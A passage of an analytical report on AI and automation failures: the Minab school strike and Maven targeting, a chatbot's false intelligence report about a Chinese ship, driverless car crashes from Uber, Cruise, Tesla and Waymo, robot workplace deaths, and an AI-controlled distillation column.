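Almost everything known about the targeting process therefore comes from anonymous officials. Those who spoke to Bloomberg about the review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff, and too much reliance on AI under time pressure. The Pentagon has published no verdict, and its officials named AI as one of several causes, so Erfan's headline, in which the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than the evidence.

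It is also unclear which part of Maven mattered. The system works with Claude, Anthropic's large language model. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, however, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Asser Institute notes that officers may not have used Claude for this strike, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that no chatbot played a decisive part.

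These doubts about Claude are compatible with Bloomberg's account because Maven has other components and can recommend a target without a chatbot. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) also reports that senior US officials openly said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. Maven therefore probably handled the Minab site, though nobody outside the government can check what it displayed.

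### The report on a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

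The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because a report in the usual format looks as though trained people have already weighed the sources, whereas someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from. The claim about the ship's cargo was also plausible, unlike NORAD's absurd missile counts in June 1980, so readers had no obvious reason to doubt it.

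The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account that officials looked more closely at the report only just before the planned operation. They discovered the chatbot's mistake and stopped. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

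One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The claim that it almost started a war is harder to accept than the claim that it was false. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly reported that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces followed the ship for weeks, and inspectors who searched it in a Saudi port found none of the suspected chemicals. The incident caused a bitter diplomatic dispute but no fighting. However, China had agreed to that search, and an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous.

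### The two errors compared

| | Minab school | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the error | An outdated database entry | A chatbot's wrong conclusion about the cargo |
| Who could have caught it | Database and imagery analysts, Maven's users, commanders, civilian-harm staff | The analyst, readers of the report, officers planning the boarding |
| Time available | About a decade to correct the entry, but perhaps only minutes to check the target | Unknown, but long enough to plan a boarding and launch aircraft |
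| When the action became irreversible | At launch or during the flight | It never did; a boarding would have become irreversible if someone had opened fire |
| Deaths | 157, by the UN's count | None |
| Possible escalation | Retaliation within an existing war | A clash between two nuclear powers |

The missile strike may still have been reversible after launch, because operators can redirect newer Tomahawks in flight through a satellite link. But somebody would have had to discover the mistake during the flight, and apparently nobody with the power to act on it did.

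A boarding has an advantage over a missile strike because it lets people inspect the target, whereas a missile destroys it without anyone on the ground first looking at what is there. If the operation had gone ahead peacefully, the Americans would have opened the containers, found no nuclear components and left. The United States would have owed China an apology, and perhaps compensation, but most of the harm would have been reversible.

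The error involving the ship killed nobody, but it may have been the more dangerous of the two because it could have escalated further. The United States and Iran were already at war, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. A fight over the ship would have involved two nuclear powers, and a nuclear war between them could have caused famine. If, for illustration, the boarding had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the expected loss would be 1,000 deaths, more than six times the number the UN counted at Minab. Nobody knows the real probability, and it may have been much lower.

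### Safeguards and luck

Officials stopped the boarding because they checked the intelligence behind the report, but the public accounts don't explain why they checked it when they did. A rule may have required the check before any boarding, which would mean a safeguard worked, or the military may have been lucky that one officer happened to be suspicious. Luck is the more likely explanation, though not a proven one, because CNN found that different military and intelligence organisations used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

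The boarding was prevented partly by luck and partly by the way such operations work. They take time to prepare and involve many people, and a commander can cancel them by radio until the last moment. These conditions would have been the same with a different analyst and a different chatbot. They gave officials a chance to find the error but did not ensure that anyone would look for it.

Minab arguably had more safeguards on paper. They failed because of decisions and neglect, not bad luck. The analyst's note went into an unconnected system, commanders bypassed the alerts, and the Pentagon had cut the civilian-harm team.

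Chance affected how many people died. If the missiles had arrived at night, they would probably have hit an empty school, and few people outside Iran might have heard of the mistake. An error of this kind somewhere on the first day was still not very surprising. If one target record in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian site as military, and the errors are independent, a list of 1,000 targets has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such error. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but the example shows how a rare data error can become likely when a fast campaign covers many targets.

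Most of the difference in deaths came from the kind of action each error set off. The safeguards around the ship were not clearly better than those around the school, but the ship operation left more room to correct a mistake, and someone checked in time.

### Whether AI was to blame

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues for human responsibility. The entry on Minab was out of date before Maven used it, and reviewers who did not compare old and new satellite photographs would have had little reason to doubt it. CNN's later reporting strengthened this argument, because commanders apparently had explicit warnings that the data were old. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

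A very similar error happened without AI in 1999, when American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. By the American account, officers meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong location for it, and the databases that should have warned them still listed the embassy at its old address. People made these mistakes with maps and ordinary databases, so removing AI would not eliminate such errors.

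Target databases have always contained errors, and slow human work was partly meant to find them. The case against the AI is that Maven condensed hours of that work into minutes, which left less time for anyone to open a recent photograph and notice a football pitch. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. If that expectation made them check less carefully, this was automation bias, and the software contributed to the deaths even though every output matched its data. Commanders chose the pace, as a defender of Palantir could point out, but software like Maven made it possible.

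Without the chatbot, the false report about the ship would probably not have existed, so this is a fairly clear case of an AI component error that the analyst then failed to catch. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst in its summary line and the chatbot in the article itself, and both explanations are partly right.

The false entry about Minab would have been in the database even without Maven, so the component error was human and administrative. A slower campaign might have reached the site later, after a proper check, or might have struck it anyway. The system failure was partly due to AI, because the military had come to depend on a fast tool that did not do the checking some of its users expected. Treating Minab as only an AI failure or only a data failure would leave either the unconnected databases or the speed at which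 people approve targets unaddressed.

A published review could settle some of this, but only if it examined the software. Central Command's chief technology officer said publicly that machine learning had helped identify targets for American strikes in Iraq. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, looked at those strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty from them, but its civilian-harm reviews did not examine the technology used to choose the targets. If the Minab review also leaves out the technology, publishing it may not show what Maven contributed.

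Governance Now's *When algorithms decide and children die* says the main danger of AI-assisted targeting is that responsibility is spread among programmers, analysts and commanders. The problem is real, but the Minab case is a weak example of it. If CNN's sources are right, identifiable officers received a warning and decided to go ahead. The secrecy of the review protects them at least as much as the software's complexity does.

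### More AI to check the intelligence

The main technical change reported since the strike is a wider use of AI. Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would rule it out, and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan treats this as a tacit admission that Maven had lacked something important. The additions could also be a sensible response to other people's mistakes, so they don't establish who was to blame.

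The idea is reasonable because software can compare new satellite images with old ones much faster than people can. It might recognise a change such as a playground appearing beside a supposed naval building. If an analyst needs an hour to recheck one target, a list of 1,000 would take 1,000 hours. If an AI check flagged 50 of them as doubtful, analysts could examine those in 50 hours. Designers can also accept many false alarms here, because a needless flag only delays a strike, while a missed school can lead to more than a hundred deaths.

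An AI check against only the main database would have confirmed the mistake at Minab, while one that included recent images or the analyst's 2019 note might have found it. Analysts would also have to keep sampling the targets that the software does not flag, or no one would catch the errors it misses. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's work on Maven, stresses that people still have a duty to verify, according to The Decoder.

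The targeting platform already had alerts in February, and commanders reportedly bypassed them, so better flags would not have solved the whole problem. A stricter design would block any target with old data until a named officer had recorded a new check. This would slow a campaign, and commanders might resist it for the same reason they bypassed the alerts.

A check inside Maven also might not catch a false report that an analyst writes with another chatbot. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" force and covers everything from campaign planning to the execution of strikes. The Pentagon's existing principles already require military AI to be traceable and reliable, and people to exercise appropriate judgment. A modest rule might have been enough in the case of the Chinese ship. Intelligence reports would have to identify any claim that came from a chatbot, and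 someone would have to trace that claim to its original source before aircraft took off.

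## Driverless cars

Driverless cars steer and brake with nobody at the wheel. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, also steer and brake, but a person has to watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. A crash involving either system rarely kills more than a few people, although one death is enough for the top severity class in ISO 26262. Manufacturers can change the software after a crash, which is why Bläsius and Siekmann chose a car as their example of a technology that improves through its accidents. Official accident reports can be used to test that idea.

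### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing its own driving software in a modified Volvo, with an operator behind the wheel. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her:

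| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
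| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not calculate that the woman was moving sideways into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The wrong labels need not have been fatal if the software had kept her earlier positions, since a car should brake for a bicycle too.

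The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did not brake for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because its designers allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely. The car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour. If the car had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the emergency, the impact speed would have been a little under 30 kilometres an hour, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

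The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been somewhat worse.

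The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Yet Uber had not corrected the fault, probably because attentive operators and luck had kept it from doing harm. After the death, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed, expected people to cross anywhere, and braked immediately. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available again. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the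 original impact. Uber reported that removing the braking delay had not increased false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 40 kilometres an hour.

### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) reconstructed what happened next, using two investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

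The car's software had been tracking the woman but lost track of her two seconds before the car hit her, and then recognised her only intermittently. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. The car would have avoided her if it had braked immediately, but it did not brake hard until it reached her. It hit her at 30 kilometres an hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it started to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour.

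The software had classified the collision as a side impact, after which it would normally move the car out of traffic. Engineers call the intended result a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that the term describes only a stable stop, not necessarily the safest option. Pulling over is often sensible, but with a person under the car, staying in place was much safer. The software failed to recognize this situation even though a side camera showed the woman's legs throughout.

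The car could have dragged the woman for up to 30 metres. It stopped sooner because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving again. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their permission to move. A ten-second wait would have done little harm in ordinary collisions and could have prevented the dragging here.

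Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that all 950 copies of the software had the defect, and that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, there would be one such collision every two and a half months to two years. Cruise wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary. It had corrected earlier faults the same way. For example, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes an error in predicting how articulated vehicles move, which one update in March 2023 removed from every affected car.

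Trial and error can therefore remove known faults, but it finds rare ones slowly, and sometimes only when they injure somebody. Companies also do not automatically learn from each other's failures. The NTSB published Uber's error in 2019, yet in 2023 Cruise's software also failed to use what its sensors had recorded about a pedestrian. The two programs failed in different ways, so copying Uber's fix might not have helped Cruise, but it might have helped to have a general requirement that software never drop a pedestrian from its calculations without an explanation.

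### Two Teslas and two trucks

Bläsius and Siekmann's example of a Tesla that mistook a truck's tarpaulin for open road resembles two fatal crashes in Florida. In one, near Williston on 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla on Autopilot. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the car's driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on Autopilot, whose design allowed long periods of inattention.

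Almost the same crash happened in Delray Beach on 1 March 2019. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the driver had switched on Autopilot's steering ten seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. It gave no warning because, at 111 kilometres an hour, the first warning came after about 25 seconds, or some 770 metres. Neither Autopilot nor the emergency braking reacted to the truck. Tesla told the NTSB that its emergency braking was not designed for crossing traffic.

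After the Williston crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers monitor drivers better and restrict systems such as Autopilot to the roads they were designed for. The other five replied with their plans. Tesla made its warnings more frequent but never officially responded. Its manual said that Autopilot was for roads without cross traffic, but the software also worked on the Delray Beach highway, which had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. Tesla held that the driver decides where the system is suitable. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had no plans to check whether carmakers imposed such limits.

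Investigators had already explained the first crash and proposed changes that might have prevented the second, but the NTSB can only make recommendations. The company or the regulator could have reversed the deployment at any time, but neither did.

### What Tesla's updates have fixed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car in the United States with Autopilot, about two million, because Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update that added warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, as updated by the end of 2025.

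It is less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA opened an investigation into the remedy in April 2024, when it closed its original Autopilot investigation. Fortune (2024) reported that Tesla had notified the regulator of 20 crashes since the update, and that investigators could find no difference between the old warnings and the new ones. The lack of a difference is more worrying than the crashes, which would not prove much among two million cars, since no update prevents every crash.

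Software updates have apparently worked better on easier problems. After reports of crashes, NHTSA investigated a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla with a phone. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026) says the regulator closed the case in April 2026, after six software updates. The feature moves cars slowly over short distances, so a remaining error would usually cause little harm.

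Tesla's more capable assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), still requires a driver's supervision despite its name. NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars with FSD in October 2025. A Xinhua report published by Sina, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), mentions 58 complaints, including some about cars that drove through red lights, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The regulator also planned to examine how the system behaves at railway crossings. In August 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) relayed a driver's account of a car on a recent version that failed to stop at an active crossing and nearly drove into a train. The account suggests that ten months of updates had not eliminated the fault, though one driver's story is weak evidence of how common it is.

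Newer fatal crashes are difficult to assess because explanations are missing from the public record. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons from its reports. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in the redacted federal records. The software did not necessarily cause a crash just because it was engaged. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* concerns a car that drove into a house in Texas and killed a woman after its driver had fully pressed the accelerator. Without the missing explanations, engineers elsewhere cannot learn from the accidents, and outsiders cannot check whether Tesla has done so.

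### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the best documented record of driving without a human at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in this way. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
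|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Pedestrian crashes with injuries were 93 percent less frequent. Front-to-rear collisions with injuries were only 48 percent less frequent, perhaps because careful driving does little to prevent a car from being hit from behind.

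The figures for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of how far people drive, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo operates. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, a national average that may be wrong for a particular city. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, excludes motorways, and covers cities with hardly any snow. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it does not show whether Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the most serious category until it has obtained the police report, so its newest figures for that category may be slightly too low. According to Quartz, the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand.

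Waymo has a strong interest in the result, but the method has passed peer review and anyone can download the data. These weaknesses are too small to explain most of the difference. If the human injury rate were only half as high as the benchmark, Waymo would still have about 64 percent fewer injury crashes. There is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they drive.

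### Why deaths need more miles

The same cannot yet be said about deaths, because they are so rare. Suppose human drivers have λ crashes of some kind per mile, and a driverless fleet reduces that rate by a fraction *r*. Over *m* miles, humans would have about λ*m* crashes, and chance makes this number vary by about √(λ*m*). To show with 95 percent confidence that the fleet is better, the reduction, *r*λ*m*, must be at least 1.64 times that variation. Solving for *m* gives

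*m* ≈ 2.7 / (*r*²λ).

American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. With that figure and Waymo's two injury benchmarks, the formula gives the following distances:

| True reduction | Any injury | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 million miles | 20 million miles | 350 million miles |
| 50% | 2.9 million miles | 51 million miles | 900 million miles |
| 20% | 18 million miles | 320 million miles | 5.6 billion miles |

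These distances are minimums, because a fleet that is exactly this much safer has only about an even chance of being proven so by then. They are also rough estimates, particularly for deaths, because the national rate includes motorways and a single fatal crash can change the result.

At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271 million miles, so only a record of zero would be statistically convincing evidence of a lower rate. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes.

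Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, its total would reach 350 million miles around the end of the year and 900 million in 2029, but not 5.6 billion until the 2050s. A growing fleet would reach these totals sooner. But the total combines many versions of the software, so it reflects the average safety of past versions better than the safety of the next one. If the cars are safer than human drivers, waiting for certainty would also mean more deaths in crashes caused by human drivers.

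### Deaths so far

According to The Washington Times (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 Tesla crashes and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and what it could do. Auto Dealer Today reports that at least 13 of the crashes NHTSA investigated were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable misuse. Adding the two crashes in Popa's article and the three that Hill and Parkinson found gives at least 18 fatal crashes, if none appears twice. The real total is probably higher, since this count omits most of the period from late 2023 to mid-2026 and all carmakers other than Tesla.

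The number of deaths is much smaller for cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's data to June 2026 include about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal, not counting any still awaiting a police report. The woman dragged by the Cruise car survived. Uber's car killed one person, but it was a test vehicle with an operator, so it belongs in neither group.

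These totals do not show which technology is safer. People drive Teslas with assistance over far greater distances and often on faster roads, and both counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

### One fault in thousands of cars

A crash harms only the people nearby, and driverless cars with the same flaw usually encounter the conditions that trigger it at different times. Deaths therefore accumulate one crash at a time, and the manufacturer can stop the fleet between crashes. A correlated failure requires something that triggers the flaw across the fleet at once.

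Flaws in driverless cars are usually shared, because every copy of a program has the same bugs. A defective batch of brake parts, by contrast, may affect one car in fifty. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists all 1,194 cars as defective. In October 2026, NHTSA began examining a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis drive too fast near schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). If the allegation is true and the cause is in the software, about 1,000 cars may be speeding near schools every school day.

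A bad update could also be the trigger. A company that can repair two million cars in a few weeks by sending them new software could break them the same way. Suppose it sends a bad update to two million cars, 5 percent of them are on the road, and all of those swerve at the same moment. If one swerve in 100 killed somebody, 1,000 people would die before the company could react. Sending the update to 1 percent of the fleet first would reduce this to about ten deaths. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the way a company releases software can matter as much as its cars' average crash rate.

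An attacker could time a failure for the worst moment, when an accidental bug would occur only by chance. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. If an attack leaves the brakes and steering working, a driver can often still use them, but passengers in Tesla's Cybercab cannot because it has no pedals or steering wheel. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the cars entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and the regulator opened an audit of their safety certification the same day.

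In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a mild correlated failure among Waymo's driverless cars by switching off traffic lights across much of the city. By Waymo's account, its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. So many asked at once that the staff could not keep up, and cars stood still at junctions and blocked traffic. Each request was a reasonable precaution for a single car, but Waymo had not planned for the whole fleet to need help at the same time. It suspended the service until the situation improved, and later gave the cars information about power cuts so they could cross such junctions more decisively.

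### Effects beyond the crash

A stopped car can endanger someone in an ambulance behind it even when its own passengers are safe. Koopman describes many incidents before October 2023 in which Cruise's cars obstructed emergency crews or traffic in San Francisco. In August 2023, one collided with a fire engine and a passenger was injured, after which California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to reduce its operations. Crash statistics leave out most of this harm because a car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything.

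The dragging accident had much larger consequences for Cruise. The department suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise acknowledges that one stated reason was that it had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the accident, that the car had dragged the woman. Michigan Public reported that the company then paused its driverless taxis everywhere and its chief executive resigned. Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce and, according to the AI Incident Database, paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion. The software error started this sequence, but the law firm that investigated for Cruise called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", since Cruise might have kept the permits if its managers had been more open.

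Public trust suffered more visibly after the Tempe accident than after the Cruise accident. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in spring 2018, after the Tempe accident. The share was 68 percent in early 2023, before the Cruise accident, and 66 percent a year later. The Cruise accident therefore apparently had little lasting effect on national opinion, though it helped end the company.

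## Factory robots and chemical plants

A factory robot that makes a wrong move can usually hurt only the people within its reach, while a chemical plant can release gas or burning liquid that endangers a nearby town.

### Deaths within a robot's reach

In 1979, a robot arm that retrieved parts in an American car factory struck and killed a worker, then kept running for half an hour before anyone found the body. It was the first death caused by a robot in the United States. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted later deaths for NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety. Layne searched a national register of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each match.

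The search found 41 deaths in 26 years, in a country where about 5,000 people die at work every year. The robot was fixed in place in 34 cases, and the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power in 32. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of these, and in 12 of those someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

A fence around a robot protects people only while they stay outside it, but they have to go inside for maintenance. In one case investigators described, somebody accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform crushed a worker. In another, a driverless forklift started again while a worker was removing debris from it. Better image recognition would probably not have saved either worker. Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking the switch before anyone goes in, which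 works because a robot, unlike a car in the fast lane, can be made safe simply by turning it off.

The count is uncertain because there is no agreed definition of a robot, and Layne thinks 41 is probably too low. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) gives an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths for a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. NIOSH expected the number to rise as more robots moved around or worked beside people, but in Layne's data it rose only from 19 deaths in the first 13 years to 22 in the next 13, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), last updated in October 2026, still cites Layne's study, so there is apparently no newer national count.

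Newer injury data are also consistent with limited harm. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* examined 77 accidents that American employers reported between 2015 and 2022. Finger amputations were common, and the study recommends sensors that can detect a single hand or foot. According to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, South Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators from 2009 to 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

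A software flaw shared by many robots could raise the toll, but fences would limit it. If a bad update made 10,000 robots lurch at once, and one in 1,000 had a person within reach, the robots would hit ten people.

### The robot that took a man for a box

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* reports that he worked for a robot installer, which had sent him to check the machine. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* gave the version that spread abroad, in which he was testing the robot's sensor when the robot mistook him for a box. The AI Incident Database includes the death and lists The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot that mistook him for a box* (2023) among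 its reports.

The police contradicted that version, which would make the accident a classic AI failure. In an Associated Press story carried by NBC Chicago, one official said the machine only moved boxes and was not an advanced robot with AI. Another said security footage showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which could have triggered the robot, and that the robot had clearly not mistaken him for a box. If so, the sensor may have correctly detected a real box.

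The BBC reported that problems with the sensor had already delayed a test run by two days. Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* adds that early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, but that the police were still checking for a defect or poor design. The reports from that week do not establish whether the sensor worked.

Cutting the power would have protected the man whether or not the robot had misread him as a box, but a better classifier would have helped only if it had. Technicians sometimes need the power on to test a sensor, so industrial robots have a slow manual mode and a handheld switch that stops all movement when released. "Human error" is a weak explanation for a death if the machine could move at full force while somebody stood next to it.

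### An AI controller in a chemical plant

Most chemical plants already run automatically. A simple controller compares a measurement, such as the level of liquid in a tank, with a target and adjusts a valve to close the gap. More advanced software predicts how the process will respond and changes the targets. Experienced operators still take over when these methods cannot control the process, for example when rain suddenly cools the equipment.

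AI can suggest targets to the operators, enter the targets itself, or move the valves directly. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, tested direct control with the chemical company JSR (Yokogawa, 2022). For 35 days in January and February 2022, an AI system ran a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. It had to keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had previously done this by adjusting the valves themselves.

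The AI learned by trial and error on a simulator that the engineers had built from the plant's design data. The engineers then compared its decisions with live data and old operating records, including those of past problems. They also asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its instructions. The AI controlled real valves only after these checks. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block dangerous actions, and its emergency shutdown system. Staff also had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned.

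The column produced only saleable product during the trial, and staff mostly only had to watch. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the system. The same AI model had kept working despite plant modifications and outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. It had also cut steam use by 40 percent compared with manual control. Yokogawa, which now sells the technology, called this the first formal adoption of such AI for direct control of a plant.

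These results show that the AI operated well on ordinary days, but they are weak evidence about rare errors. By the same calculation as for aviation software, 35 days without a dangerous error show with 95 percent confidence only that such errors happen less than once in about 12 days. A full year without one would lower that limit to once in four months. To show that such errors happen less than once in ten years, testers would need 30 years without one on a single column, or one year without one across 30 similar columns. Until they have that evidence, the plant's safety depends mainly on the interlocks and the shutdown system.

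### What an overfilled column did in Texas City

Operators lost track of the liquid level in another distillation column at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005, in a disaster that involved no AI. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), they were restarting the column after maintenance and pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly after one o'clock, the liquid stood 48 metres high in the 52-metre tower, while the control system indicated 2.4 metres.

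EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005) reported that the gauge had falsely shown the level falling back towards normal all morning. A separate high-level alarm failed. Dirt covered the glass through which workers could have checked the level directly, and the column had no automatic shutdown to stop the pumping.

The liquid spilled over the top into a pipe, and its weight forced open three relief valves. For six minutes the valves discharged into a 1950s system with no flare to burn off the release safely. Liquid shot out of the system's stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. It damaged houses up to three-quarters of a mile away, and officials told 43,000 people to stay indoors.

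All the dead were contractors in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the release. If the trailers had been farther away, the same overfilled column might have killed almost no one. BP had also misjudged the danger because few of its workers suffered ordinary injuries such as falls and cut fingers, but a refinery with few such injuries can still be close to an explosion.

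BP could have learned about the danger of overfilling before Texas City. In 1994, a similar overfilling caused an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. British inspectors recommended automatic devices to prevent overfilling and directed the lessons to the industry, including BP. Nine months after Texas City, a failed level gauge contributed to the overfilling of another column at a BP refinery in Indiana.

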